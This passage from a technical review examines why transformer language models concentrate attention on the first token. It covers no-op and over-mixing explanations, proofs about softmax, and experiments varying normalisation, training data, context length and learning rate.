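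Guo and colleagues analysed this switching with an artificial task called Bigram-Backcopy. In this task, the next token usually depends only on the current one, so attending to earlier tokens doesn't help predict it. A few tokens are triggers, and the token after a trigger is a copy of the one before it. For example, if # is a trigger, the sequence "k m #" continues with "m". A head can solve the copying part by attending to the previous token at every trigger and to the start token everywhere else.

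The analysis does not explain how the process begins. Súkeník, Lampert and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sink vs. diagonal patterns as mechanisms for attention switch and oversmoothing prevention* that it covers only the late stage of training, when the head already attends somewhat to the start token. Su and colleagues also list the sink's early development among the gaps in the no-op account.

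### Experiments that move or remove the sink

These heads show that a model can use the first token as an off switch. To test whether the need for an off switch causes the sink, Gu and colleagues gave models other ways to switch heads off. They trained Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters, not counting word embeddings, on 5 billion tokens of text. In some models, they gave each head an extra learned key, called a key bias, that every token could attend to but that did not belong to any token in the text. In one version, they fixed this key's value vector at zero, so attending to it added nothing to the head's output.

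| Change to the model | Sink rate on the added key (%) | Sink rate on the first text token (%) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 18.18 | 3.73 |
| Learned token before the text | 74.12 | 0.00 | 3.72 |
| Learned key and value | 72.76 | 0.04 | 3.72 |
| Learned key, value fixed at zero | 73.34 | 0.00 | 3.72 |
| Learned value only | – | 17.53 | 3.73 |

Whenever the model had an additional key, the attention sink moved off the first token, even if the key's value vector was empty. Adding only a learned value to the head's output, regardless of the attention weights, made almost no difference. The sink therefore depends on a key that can absorb attention weight, whether or not that key's value carries any information.

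The added keys attracted about four times as many sink heads as the first token did in the ordinary model, but the loss barely improved. A high sink rate may partly reflect how easily heads can attend to an uninformative key, rather than how much the model gains from doing so.

To test whether the target has to be harmless, Gu and colleagues then gave the added key a fixed value vector and varied the vector's length across models. The sink rate on the added key fell from 70.03% at length 1 to 44.43% at length 5 and 1.51% at length 20, while the rate on the first token rose to 25.88%. The loss stayed between 3.71 and 3.72, so the models performed equally well when the sink returned to the first token.

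This result favours the no-op account over a simple version of the over-mixing account. A fixed vector contains no information from other tokens, so attending to it would prevent mixing however long the vector was, yet the models stopped using it when it became long. The evidence is not conclusive, because adding a long vector to every token also makes the tokens' hidden states point in more similar directions.

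Another set of experiments removed the requirement that weights sum to 1. The sigmoid function converts each score separately into a weight between 0 and 1, so a head can give every token a weight near zero. In the small models, sigmoid attention reduced the sink rate to 0.44%. When Gu and colleagues divided the sigmoid weights by their sum, so that they again summed to 1, the rate was 30.24%. Because both versions used the sigmoid function, this is good evidence that normalisation causes the difference.

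The effect persisted in models with 1 billion parameters, where the sink rate was 45.11% with softmax attention and 2.46% with unnormalised sigmoid attention. Removing the sink did not consistently raise the loss. The sigmoid model had the higher loss at this size, 3.10 against 3.07, but the lower loss among the small models, 3.70 against 3.73. Gu and colleagues calculated the sink rate for unnormalised attention by dividing the weights by their sum after training, so their figures show that the first token lost its advantage over other tokens, but not how much attention the heads gave in total.

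The success of such designs shows that normalisation contributes to the sink. Su and colleagues also consider it strong causal support for the no-op account, but the over-mixing account predicts the same result, because a head with small weights everywhere also mixes very little. Gu and colleagues themselves conclude only that the sink comes "at least partially" from the dependence between attention weights.

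### When softmax leaves no other way to do nothing

Ran-Milo, who also worked on the GPT-2 circuit study, proved that a softmax model has to form a sink for one type of task. In this task, each sequence begins with a start token that has no content. The other tokens have random content, and one of them is marked as the trigger. The model must output the average of all tokens so far except the start token when it reaches the trigger, and zero at every other position.

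The theorem for one-layer models covers any small numbers ε and δ. If a model's error is low enough, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, every non-trigger position *i* satisfies

$$a_{i,1}\ge 1-\varepsilon$$

The proof assumes, for contradiction, that an accurate model gives an ordinary token noticeable weight at a position where the output must be zero. Adding tokens can only lower a softmax weight, so the token has at least as much weight in a shorter sequence, where no other value vectors can cancel its contribution as they might in a longer one. Its value vector must therefore be close to zero, and the same holds for a range of possible contents. If two clearly different tokens from this range each precede a trigger in separate sequences, the correct averages differ, but the model's outputs are nearly the same because both value vectors are close to zero. The model must then make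 a large error, which contradicts the assumption that it is accurate.

ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and does not make the weights sum to 1, can solve the same task without attending to the start token. Ran-Milo trained small models on 16-token sequences. As predicted, the one-layer softmax model put nearly all its weight on the start token at non-trigger positions, while the ReLU model put almost none there.

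The guarantee is much weaker for deeper models. At least one layer must have a sink at one or more non-trigger positions, but it could be any layer. In a trained model with four layers of four heads each, one head ignored the start token while others formed clear sinks. The theorem covers only stacks of single-head attention layers without feed-forward networks or residual connections, although the deeper models in the experiments had residual connections. It also assumes low error on the worst possible input, whereas language models are trained to minimise average error.

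The start token is also the only token without content in the task, so there is no other obvious candidate for the sink. In a model without a start token, the first token is an ordinary word. The theorem does not explain how that word becomes a suitable sink, but the massive activation does, because after normalisation it hides almost everything specific to the word.

Súkeník and colleagues also object to the proof's assumption that any two tokens that can appear together anywhere in a sequence can also appear in the second and third positions. The opening of a real text often differs from the rest, and position vectors give the same word different representations in different places. They prove a more general result that accounts for position vectors and avoids this assumption. In their version, some tokens need an output of zero, and others need a copy of an earlier token.

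They consider two alternatives to the sink, and rule out both under certain conditions:

- A token could attend to several others whose value vectors cancel out. This fails if all the hidden states lie on one side of a plane through the origin and the value matrix preserves every dimension they use. An average of such vectors cannot be zero.
- A token could attend to itself and have a value vector of zero. This fails if a later token may need to copy it, because the copy would contain nothing.

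The first condition seems realistic. In the middle layers of GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma 7B, the hidden state of every ordinary token measured was either orthogonal to the start token's or pointed away from it (a cosine similarity of zero or less).

Both proofs concern heads that must output almost exactly zero. A real model may tolerate a small unwanted update, or cancel it with another head or a feed-forward network. The proofs therefore show that a sink can be the only way for a softmax head to turn off completely, but not how many heads in a language model need to do so.

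### Protection against over-mixing

The over-mixing account concerns the network as a whole. Suppose two tokens have hidden states of 0 and 10, and each layer replaces the second state with the average of the two. The difference shrinks to 5, then 2.5, and is only about 0.01 after ten layers. In a real model, the residual stream preserves much of the original state and feed-forward networks can restore differences, so the states converge more slowly.

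Barbero and colleagues distinguish two forms of this problem. In rank collapse, the hidden states of all tokens approach their common average as the network gets deeper. In representational collapse, the hidden states of the last two tokens become almost identical as the text before them gets longer. Rank collapse implies representational collapse, but the hidden states of the last two tokens can become alike while those of earlier tokens remain distinct.

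To measure mixing, Barbero and colleagues consider how much the final hidden state of token *j* can change after a small change to token *i* at the input. For a network with *L* layers, they derive the bound

$$\left\|\frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}}\right\|\le C^L\sum_{\text{paths}}\;\prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\bar a^{(\ell)}_{k_\ell,k_{\ell-1}},\qquad \bar a^{(\ell)}_{m,n}=\sum_h a^{(\ell,h)}_{m,n}+\delta_{mn}$$

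A path is a route the change could take through the network, from token $k_0=i$ at the input to token $k_L=j$ at the end. Each step contributes the attention weight between its two tokens, summed over all heads *h*. The term $\delta_{mn}$ represents the residual stream and is 1 if the change stays at the same token and 0 otherwise. The constant *C* limits how much one layer can amplify a change. The published theorem divides $\delta_{mn}$ by the number of heads, but its proof leads to the form given here.

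In a model with two layers of one head each, a change to the second of three tokens can reach the third token in either the first layer or the second. If every token spreads its attention evenly, these two paths contribute 0.44 and 0.50 to the effect on the third token, for a total of 0.94. If the second and third tokens instead give 0.9 of their attention to the first token and spread the rest evenly, the total falls to 0.11.

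Attention to the first token is especially effective at reducing this sum because the causal mask blocks any path from a later token through it. A sink in the middle of a text could still pass on changes from the tokens before it. The over-mixing account therefore offers a reason for the sink's position, whereas the no-op account requires only some token with a suitable key and a short value vector.

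The bound is an upper limit, so lowering it does not necessarily reduce the actual effect. The derivation also treats attention weights as fixed, even though changing a token would change its query and key.

Barbero and colleagues tested the idea in Gemma 7B with a short passage about Shakespeare. They changed "the greatest writer" to "the best writer", which kept the number of tokens the same, and measured how far the change spread through the hidden states. Removing the start token made the effect of the change much larger and the attention patterns smoother. In another test, they asked the model to add increasingly long lists of numbers. The final hidden states were more distinct with the start token than without it, and the gap widened as the lists grew.

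These tests support the account only weakly. The Shakespeare test used one pair of prompts, and removing the start token has effects besides removing a limit on mixing. The remaining attention weights must grow to make up for the missing weight, as they did when Xiao and colleagues deleted the opening tokens from memory, and a model that relies on its start token may also fail in other ways without it.

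A better test keeps the text intact and changes only the attention pattern. When Súkeník and colleagues replaced each head's attention weights in Llama-3-8B with a uniform average over the available tokens, the hidden states became much more similar. The same happened in Gemma 7B, GPT2-XL and Mistral-7B.

They also showed that the effect of denser attention depends on the head's value and output matrices, which can strengthen or weaken the differences between tokens. If the matrices strengthen the differences, averaging removes some of that benefit and makes the tokens more alike. If they weaken the differences enough, averaging can leave the tokens more distinct than they would otherwise be. About half of the heads met the mathematical condition for the first case, and few met the condition for the second.

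Widespread attention would therefore make tokens more alike in these trained models. A model trained with such attention from the start might not have the same problem, because its value and output matrices could adapt.

### What the trend with model size shows

If deeper and larger networks are more vulnerable to over-mixing, they should have stronger sinks. Barbero and colleagues tested this in three Llama 3.1 models, using the first 64 tokens of 170 texts and a strict threshold of 0.8. The last column of the table is calculated from the total number of heads and the sink rate.

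| Model | Layers | Heads in total | Sink rate (%) | Heads below the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 45.97 | about 550 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73.49 | about 1,360 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78.29 | about 3,500 |

The rate rises with size, as the account predicts. However, the three models differ in depth, width, number of heads and probably some details of training, so the comparison does not show which difference causes the rise. The no-op account could also explain the trend. A model with sixteen times as many heads may have more specialised heads, whose functions do not apply to most texts. The number of heads below the threshold still grows more than sixfold, so the largest model also has many more active heads.

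The trend also depends on the measure. Gu and colleagues compared several model families at a threshold of 0.3 and found a clear increase with size only in Pythia. At that threshold, 99% of the heads in Llama-3-8B already count as sink heads, so a larger model can hardly score higher. The stricter threshold can separate models that score alike at 0.3, but it measures how strong the sinks are more than how many heads have one.

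Barbero and colleagues also found more sinks in small models trained on longer contexts, and they conclude that sinks are necessary for learning to use long contexts. Results from Gu and colleagues suggest that this claim is too strong. Their sink-free model with 1 billion parameters and unnormalised sigmoid attention reached nearly the same loss as its softmax counterpart. If over-mixing was a serious problem at that size, the model must have controlled it without a sink, perhaps by keeping all its attention weights small.

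The evidence is more consistent with the narrower claim that deep networks benefit from a way to limit mixing, and that the sink provides one when attention weights have to sum to 1. Directly comparing how fast tokens become alike in large models with and without sinks would test this claim better than the trend with size does.

### Why heads rarely attend to their own token instead

A head can also avoid mixing if each token attends only to itself, which appears as a diagonal line in attention maps. Over-mixing alone therefore cannot explain why the first token receives so much more attention. Súkeník and colleagues found the diagonal pattern in only a few heads. The share of heads with at least 40% of their attention on the diagonal was 9.5% in Gemma 7B, 6% in GPT-2 medium and 0.6% in Llama-3.1-8B. Even in the Llama model, these heads made up more than a tenth of those that were not sinks.

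They argue that a sink usually requires smaller weights. Suppose that a head has to distinguish *n* tokens whose vectors are all at right angles, and that it needs a score advantage of κ for its preferred target. For a sink, every query has to match the same key. For a diagonal pattern, each query has to match a different key. The cost under weight decay is then

$$\text{sink: }\kappa\sqrt{n}\qquad\qquad \text{diagonal: }\kappa n$$

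For 100 tokens, the sink costs 10κ and the diagonal pattern 100κ.

A sink with a value vector of zero leaves the hidden state unchanged, while a head that attends to the current token (the diagonal pattern) adds that token's own value vector. If useful, this update can reduce what the feed-forward network has to compute. Otherwise, later parts of the model have to remove it, so neither pattern always leaves less computation for the rest of the model.

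Súkeník and colleagues trained single transformer blocks on a version of the copying task and measured the total size of their weights. They estimated that, for texts of more than 100 tokens, doubling the length increased this total by about 6% with a sink and 92% with a diagonal pattern. The models were small and used absolute position vectors, and the theory does not yet fully cover rotary embeddings.

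Weight decay can strongly encourage the sink, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because the sink also forms without it. In the small models of Gu and colleagues, the sink rate was 15.20% without weight decay and 18.18% at the usual setting. It reached 41.08% when they made weight decay five times as strong, although the loss also rose, from 3.73 to 3.80. Even stronger weight decay damaged training, and the sink disappeared.

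### Different computations behind similar sinks

A high attention weight on one token shows where a head is attending, but not whether the head is idle. Fesser and colleagues distinguish two kinds of sink that both look like a vertical stripe on an attention map: a no-op sink, whose value vector is close to zero, and a broadcast sink, whose longer value vector adds the same information to many tokens.

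Researchers trained small models on two tasks, each designed to require a different behavior from attention. In the first, a head had to output zero for some tokens and reproduce the rest. In every run, it learned to use a sink with a value vector close to zero, instead of cancelling several value vectors against each other. In the second, the model had to add a transformed copy of one selected token to all the others. It again learned to concentrate attention on a single token, but that token's value vector was about as long as those of ordinary tokens.

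Vision transformers, which process images as sequences of small patches, contain both no-op and broadcast sinks. In DINOv2-G, the no-op sinks had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length, while the broadcast sinks had value vectors of ordinary length. Fesser and colleagues confirmed the difference by changing these vectors. Setting a no-op sink's value vector to zero had little effect on the patches' final hidden states, but replacing it with an ordinary value vector changed them much more. Setting a broadcast sink's value vector to zero also changed them substantially.

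Replacing a broadcast sink's value vector with one from another image had a much smaller effect than replacing it with an ordinary vector, so most of what these sinks contributed was the same for every image.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to language models. Attention in a vision transformer runs in both directions, so a sink can collect information from the whole image before passing it on. The first token of a decoder-only model cannot do this, and in the layers where its hidden state is almost the same for every input, it could pass on little more than a fixed vector.

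Even a fixed vector could be useful. Súkeník and colleagues cite a proposal by Zhang and colleagues (2025) that sinks mark later tokens with a shared component, which subsequent layers can use. They also cite a study of small transformers in which counting tokens sometimes requires a sink. A head could count by giving equal scores to the start token and to each of *n* matching tokens, and very low scores to everything else. The start token's weight would be 1/(*n* + 1), so the size of its contribution would indicate *n* even though the start token contains no information about the text.

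## Whether training data such as short posts explains the pattern

The internet contains many short conversational posts, and the first word of a post often indicates what kind of message it is. A language model trained on enough of them might learn to attend to the first word, and then do the same with every other kind of text. On this view, first-token attention comes from the training data rather than from softmax, the causal mask or the need for a no-op.

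Experiments mostly count against short posts as the explanation, because the attention sink gets stronger when the first token carries no information about the text. Training data does affect how strong the sink is and where it forms, but apparently not through the meaning of the opening word. The amount of text, the presence of a token that never changes, and the positions at which the model has to make predictions all matter more.

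### The conjecture and its predictions

The posts "Why is it so cold today" and "Glad it is so cold today" share their last three words, but the first probably ends with a question mark and the second probably does not. An attention head can distinguish them by attending to the opening word, which a model limited to the last three words would miss. Opening words such as "Thanks", "Congratulations" and "Anyone" are similarly informative. The opening word is also easy to find because it is always in the same position and at most a few dozen tokens away. Training should therefore favor heads that attend to it. Since a model uses the same weights for all text, these heads could also attend to the first word of articles and books, where it matters much less.

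If this is the cause of the sink, three things should follow:

- Attention to the first token should depend on which word it is, and should weaken if that word is random during training.
- Models trained on shorter texts should attend to the first token more.
- Heads that attend to the first token should pass on information about it.

The last prediction is wrong for most sink heads. The first token's value vectors are usually short, and once the token has a massive activation, normalisation removes nearly everything specific to the word. Some heads in the earliest layers could get information about the opening word before the massive activation appears, but Gu and colleagues found that sinks are generally weaker in those layers.

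Trained models also show little sign that the attention depends on which word comes first. Ran-Milo and colleagues erased the first token's word embedding in GPT-2, with almost no effect on the sink. In other models, most sink heads persist even when the input is random tokens. Li and colleagues created a sink at a later token in already trained models by changing only which tokens it could attend to, so the new sink cannot have come from what usually appears at that position in the training text.

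Start tokens are another problem for the conjecture. *From Attention to Activation* (2024) reports that the first token in GPT-2 Medium receives 52% of all attention and is the most attended token for 76% of the pairs of head and attending token. The paper calls this dominance "particularly puzzling" in models such as Llama 2, whose first token is always the same start token. A token that is identical in every input cannot reveal the kind of message, and the causal mask prevents it from collecting that information from later words. The opening word of a post is the second token in these models, so the conjecture predicts that the sink would be at the second token.

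The sink also appears when the first token is far away. Xiao and colleagues averaged the last token's attention over 256 texts of 4,096 tokens each. In every layer except the lowest two, a large share of that attention went to the first token, often more than half. The first word of a text rarely helps predict a word thousands of tokens later. This is weaker evidence against the short-post explanation than the evidence from the start token, because a pattern learned from short posts might persist in long texts where it no longer helps.

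### What the first position contains during training

Developers usually pack training data, which means they join all the documents into one long sequence, with a marker at each boundary, and cut it into chunks of equal length. In the experiments of Gu and colleagues, a chunk has 2,048 tokens and can begin anywhere in a document. The conjecture, however, depends on each post being a separate training sequence, with its opening word in first position.

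Suppose a training set contains only 30-token posts, each followed by a marker. A 2,048-token chunk then holds about 66 posts. About one chunk in 31 begins with the first token of a post, and the rest begin mid-post or at a marker. A token halfway through a chunk is about 33 posts away from the chunk's first token, which belongs to an unrelated post.

Even with this extreme training set, a model would gain little information by attending to the first position, because the useful word would be the one after the most recent marker, which could be anywhere in the chunk. A model that learned from short posts in this way should attend heavily to the start of every post in a chunk, not just the start of the chunk.

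The conjecture could still apply to models that process each post separately. Some developers use intra-document masking, which stops tokens from attending to other documents in the same chunk, so the earliest token that a post's tokens can attend to is the post's own first token. But the small models that Gu and colleagues trained developed attention sinks with ordinary packing, on a mixture of articles, code, books and other text. Sinks therefore do not require separate posts, though separate posts might contribute to them.

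### Random and fixed tokens

Gu and colleagues tested how the first token's content affects attention sinks. After packing the text, they replaced the first token of every chunk with one drawn at random from the vocabulary, trained the model as usual, and measured its sink rate on ordinary text. They also tried random tokens in other positions, and tokens that were the same in every chunk. All these models had about 60 million parameters.

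| Change to each training chunk | Sink rate on token 1 (%) | Sink rate on token 2 (%) | Sink rate on token 3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.18 | – | – |
| Token 1 random | 27.03 | – | – |
| Token 2 random | 20.99 | – | – |
| Tokens 1 and 2 random | 1.98 | 14.08 | – |
| Token 1 always the same | 74.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Token 2 always the same | 0.00 | 69.03 | 0.00 |
| Token 3 always the same | 0.00 | 0.00 | 69.64 |

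A random first token raised the sink rate by nearly nine percentage points. In a model with 80 heads, that is an increase from about 15 sink heads to about 22. The difference is probably not just noise, since four runs with different batch sizes gave rates between 16.19% and 18.18%. If the conjecture were right, the sink rate should have fallen, because a random token gives no clue to the rest of the text.

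The test shows that a sink can form without an informative first token, but not what would happen if the first token were reliably informative during training. Packing had already made the first token a poor guide to most of the chunk, so the random token did not replace an informative opening word.

A likely reason for the increase is the conflict Peng and colleagues described between predicting the second token and forming a sink. A random first token doesn't help predict the second, so the model can discard the first token's identity without making that prediction worse.

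The fixed tokens fit this explanation even better. A token that is the same in every chunk contains no information about the text, yet it attracted around four times as many sink heads as an ordinary first token. This also happened in the second and third positions, where the token could attend to those before it. A model can therefore use a constant token near the start of its training chunks as a sink, instead of relying on the causal mask to identify one. The data clearly determines where the sink forms in this case, but the sink forms on the least informative token available, which is the opposite of what the conjecture predicts.

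The runs with two random tokens are harder to explain. The sink moved to the second token and became somewhat weaker, and Gu and colleagues report that it tended to disappear when they added more random tokens. Lack of information cannot fully explain the move, because the sink stayed on the first token when only the second was random. The sink may depend on which early predictions the model can improve. When the first two tokens are random, no model can predict the second from the first, and the second doesn't help predict the third.

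Another experiment suggests that the prediction task affects the sink's position. In ordinary training, the first token is the only one the model never has to predict. Gu and colleagues used prefix language modelling to exempt the first five tokens from prediction. The sink still formed on a single token in each text, but that token could be any of the five. Prefix language modelling also changes the attention mask, normally by letting the exempt tokens attend to one another in both directions, so the experiment does not separate the mask's effect from the exemption's.

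### Keeping documents apart

Intra-document masking tests the conjecture better than ordinary packing does, because it makes a document's opening word the first token that later tokens in the document can attend to. If models attend to the first token because opening words are informative, intra-document masking should strengthen the sink.

Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on 30 billion tokens, with and without this kind of masking. They trained some models with only a marker at the end of each document, and others with a start token at the beginning as well.

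| Masking in training | Markers in training | Test input | Sink rate (%) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary causal mask | End only | Text | 65.15 | 2.70 |
| Intra-document | End only | Text | 28.23 | 2.67 |
| Intra-document | Start and end | Start token and text | 83.33 | 2.67 |
| Intra-document | Start and end | Text | 50.24 | 2.68 |

Without a start token, intra-document masking cut the sink rate by more than half, although the model predicted text slightly better. Barbero and colleagues write that the sink is only slightly weaker when training includes no start token. That fairly describes their models with an ordinary causal mask, but with intra-document masking, training without a start token lowered the sink rate from 83.33% to 28.23%.

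The drop could occur because turning a token into a sink erases its identity, so an informative opening word makes a worse sink. With ordinary packing, the model loses little information this way, because only one token in each chunk is in the first position and it is usually an arbitrary fragment. With intra-document masking, the first token of every document can attend only to itself, so the early layers would mark all of them in the same way. The model would then lose the opening word of each document, which is useful for predicting the next word and perhaps many later ones. A start token avoids this loss, because the model can use it as the sink and keep the opening word.

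Barbero and colleagues did not test this explanation. Intra-document masking also shortens the text available to most tokens, which could itself weaken the sink. However, adding the start token restores the sink while lengthening the text by at most one token, so the shorter context is very unlikely to be the only cause of the drop.

The model trained with a start token still had a sink rate of 50.24% when the test text lacked one. Its training data presumably included many chunks that began partway through a document and so had no start token. When Barbero and colleagues put a start token at the beginning of every training chunk, the sink disappeared on text without one.

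### Shorter training contexts

The conjecture also predicts stronger sinks in models trained on shorter texts. Barbero and colleagues varied the context length, which is the number of tokens in each training chunk, from 128 to 2,048. Each model had about 120 million parameters and was trained on 5 billion tokens. Sinks were almost absent in the model with a context of 128 tokens and became more common as the context grew, while the losses remained similar.

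Five billion tokens make about 39 million chunks of 128 tokens, compared with 2.4 million chunks of 2,048. The model with the shortest context therefore had 16 times as many first tokens to learn from, each at most 127 positions away, yet it developed the weakest sink.

A short context differs from a short post, however. A 128-token chunk of a novel usually begins mid-sentence, and its first word gives little information about the rest. The experiment is evidence against the idea that a nearby first token is enough to produce the pattern, but it does not test whether a real opening word contributes to it.

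Sun and colleagues obtained a different result with their 7-billion-parameter models when they changed the range of positions whose predictions counted towards the training loss.

| Positions that count towards the loss | Sink rate (%) | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 42.1 | 5,411 | 12.4 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 46.3 | 4,442 | 10.6 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 46.0 | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0 | 38,470 | 10.1 |
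| 1,024 to 5,120 | 8.0 | 42,365 | 10.1 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 1.2 | 7,193 | 10.6 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 5.8 | 30,634 | 10.0 |

The sink was almost as common with a maximum of 256 tokens as with 4,096, whereas the small models of Barbero and colleagues needed longer contexts to form sinks. Model size or training length may explain the difference. In the smaller models, sinks formed faster with longer contexts, and Barbero and colleagues expected them to become sharper with further training, so a short context might delay the sink without preventing it. The studies agree on the point that matters most for the conjecture, since neither found that the sink became more common as the maximum length fell.

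The lower half of the table is the best evidence for explanations based on short texts. When predictions at the early positions were no longer scored, the sink rate fell from 46.0% to 13.0% or less. The rate also fell when Sun and colleagues kept the scored range the same length but moved it to positions 1,024 to 5,120 or 2,048 to 6,144, so a smaller number of scored predictions cannot explain the drop. They conclude that sinks are "fundamentally a byproduct of short-context training", and that the first token gives heads a simple way to exclude distant text when only nearby words are useful.

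This conclusion is about how many tokens the model can use for a prediction, so it applies to the opening of a novel as much as to a post. Sun and colleagues did not vary the kind of text or the meaning of the first word. Their result therefore supports the claim that training a model to predict from little context encourages sinks, which is weaker than the conjecture.

The no-op account offers a possible reason. Suppose the value vectors all have length 1 and point in unrelated directions. The average of four such vectors typically has length 0.5, and the average of 2,048 about 0.02. Late in a text, a head with no relevant information to retrieve can therefore spread its attention evenly with little harm, but near the start this would add a large, irrelevant update. If early predictions do not count toward the training loss, a sink that prevents this update is less useful.

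The sink could also have moved. When the first 1,000 or more positions do not count towards the loss, the model can use any of those tokens as a sink without harming a prediction that does count. In the prefix experiment, the sink settled on various tokens within the exempt stretch. If the same happened here, a sink rate that counts only the first token would fall even though the heads still had a sink. The massive activations grew about tenfold in three of the four models, which is consistent with this explanation but does not prove it, because earlier experiments showed that activations can grow while sinks weaken. Measuring attention to every token in the exempt stretch would show whether the sink moved.

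In the models of Barbero and colleagues without a start token, intra-document masking weakened the sink, even though it gives the model many more predictions near the start of a document. Training on more predictions with little context was therefore not enough to strengthen the sink in these models. The harm from erasing informative opening words may outweigh the benefit of early predictions, or the benefit may appear only in larger models.

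Gu and colleagues trained models with sliding windows, which let each token attend only to a limited number of recent tokens. Tokens near the start of a text, whose windows still included the first token, attended to it as usual. For later tokens, the oldest token in the window typically did not become a sink, so the models had not learned to attend to whichever available token was earliest. When the window was small enough, no sink formed. A small window makes every prediction depend on nearby text, but it also hides the first token from most later tokens, which makes the first token a poor place for a sink.

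### The amount of training and its settings

The sink rate can change greatly even when the kind of training text stays the same. In the standard run of Gu and colleagues, the sink appeared between 1,000 and 2,000 training steps and kept strengthening until training ended at 20,000 steps. Sun and colleagues found that training their 7-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens instead of 100 billion raised the sink rate from 46.0% to 63.3%.

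The amount of distinct text also matters. Gu and colleagues reduced the training set from 5 billion tokens to as few as 50 million without changing the number of steps or the batch size. Each model still processed about 20 billion tokens, so training went through the smallest set about 400 times, compared with four times for the largest. The sink did not develop in the models trained on sets of 50 million and 100 million tokens, where the sink rate stayed below 1%.

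These two models also overfitted, improving on their training text while getting worse on new text. Gu and colleagues argue that the lack of data, not the overfitting, prevented the sink, but their evidence is not strong enough to separate the two. Overfitting began between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, just when the sink appears in the standard run, so it could have interrupted the sink's development. In either case, a large and varied set of texts seems necessary for a sink to form, at least in small models. This does not follow from the conjecture, because a small collection of posts would still contain many informative opening words.

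The learning rate, which controls how much the weights change at each step, has a larger effect than most changes to the data. Gu and colleagues measured a sink rate of 2.90% at a learning rate of 0.0001 and 32.23% at 0.0008, both in runs of 20,000 steps. They also trained models at low learning rates for proportionally more steps, to check whether a low rate only delays the sink.

| Learning rate | Training steps | Sink rate (%) | Loss |
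|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0008 | 10,000 | 23.44 | 3.79 |
| 0.0004 | 20,000 | 18.18 | 3.73 |
| 0.0002 | 40,000 | 16.81 | 3.68 |
| 0.0001 | 80,000 | 6.29 | 3.67 |

The extra steps did not make up for the lower learning rate. The model with the weakest sink also had the lowest loss, so a weak sink does not necessarily mean a model has learned less about language.

Sun and colleagues call the sink rate a good indicator of "optimization health". In their models, the rate rose from 18.6% to 51.5% as the learning rate increased from 0.000075 to 0.0006, and perplexity improved from 11.8 to 10.0. At twice that learning rate, the sink rate fell and perplexity worsened. A poorly chosen setting for the optimiser's running averages also reduced the sink rate, to 20.9%. But when they kept the learning rate constant instead of lowering it during training, the sink rate rose to 56.8% while perplexity worsened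 from 10.1 to 10.7. Together with the small models in the table, this suggests that large updates promote the sink, and that the sink accompanies good predictions only within a certain range.

Weight decay also affects the sink, as seen in the small models discussed earlier. These settings could confound any test of the conjecture. A model trained on posts and one trained on books could differ in their sink rates simply because the same learning rate suited one set of texts better.

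Results from instruction training give the conjecture little support. This training exposes a model to many dialogues, often with typical opening words, but it left the sink rate of the Llama models almost unchanged and lowered that of Mistral-7B. This is only weak evidence against the conjecture, because over 90% of the heads in the base models were already sink heads, so the rate had little room to rise.

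### Why short inputs can appear to have stronger sinks

One published result seems to link short texts to first-token attention. In *The Singular Anchor* (2025), Khalil compared GPT-2, Llama and Mistral models on five categories of text. In all three families, the first token received far more attention than the next few tokens, by more than six standard deviations. First-token attention was highest for short texts and lowest for code.

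This finding describes how a trained model responds to its input, but the conjecture is about training data. A model could attend more to the first token in short inputs even if its training set contained no short posts. The result would be relevant only if the same heads responded more to the opening words of posts than to other first tokens, with text length held constant.

Text length can also affect the measurement, as it does the sink rate. The first token gives itself a weight of 1, which adds 0.2 to the average over all positions in a 5-token text but only 0.016 in a 64-token text. A head that gives the first token exactly half of its attention at every later position therefore averages 0.60 on the short text and 0.51 on the long one.

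Text length still affects the average when the first position is left out. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives the first token an average of 0.32 from the other four positions of the short text, compared with 0.06 from the other 63 positions of the long one. A fair comparison has to use the same positions in both texts, for example the attention that tokens 33 through 64 give the first token in texts of at least 64 tokens.

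A very short post has no late positions, so it can only be compared with the opening of a longer text. If the fifth token of a post gives more attention to the first token than the fifth token of an article does, length is not the explanation. The kind of text could explain the difference, but the opening words might also differ.

Khalil's result for code may instead come from heads that are active on code and dormant on ordinary prose, such as the one Guo and colleagues found in Llama-2-7B. Such heads would lower the average attention to the first token in code. Gu and colleagues found similar sink rates for code and other kinds of text when all the samples had 64 tokens. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because a sink rate can stay the same while average attention changes.

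### A training comparison that could decide the question

None of these experiments trained a model mainly on short posts and let it process each post separately. The experiments that changed the tokens at the start of the training text used models of 60 to 120 million parameters. Those with 7-billion-parameter models varied the context length and the training settings, but not the opening words. Informative openings may still contribute to the sink in large models, even though they are not necessary for it.

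A direct test would train otherwise identical models on three sets of text, with intra-document masking and no start token:

- short posts in their original form;
- the same posts, with their opening words exchanged at random between posts;
- passages from long documents, cut at random places to the same lengths as the posts.

Exchanging the opening words between posts would preserve the length of the posts and the frequency of each opening word, but remove the connection between that word and the rest of the message. If the conjecture is right, the original posts should produce the strongest sink. If the sink depends only on how often a model is trained to predict from little context, all three sets should produce similar sinks. If an informative first token makes a worse sink, as the results with random tokens and intra-document masking suggest, the posts with exchanged openings should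 produce a stronger sink than the originals.

The models would need enough training for sinks to form, with a learning rate suited to each model's training text. Each would also need several training runs, since small changes to the settings can move the sink rate by a few percentage points. All the models should then be tested on the same texts, at the same length and with the same threshold for counting a sink.

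Researchers would also need to check whether the heads use information from the first token. They could replace its value vector with one from a post that begins differently, while leaving the attention weights unchanged. If the model's predictions then shifted towards the other kind of message, the heads would be using the opening word as the conjecture supposes. If the predictions barely changed, even a strong attention sink in the model trained on posts would not be evidence that it had learned to use information from that token.

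## Inputs that lack the expected first token

A deployed model can lose the first token its attention heads rely on when software omits the start token used throughout training, or deletes the earliest tokens from memory to make room for a long text. Either change can make a model's predictions useless, but some models are barely affected. The difference seems to depend on whether the model can still use another token as an attention sink.

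### A start token fixed in first place

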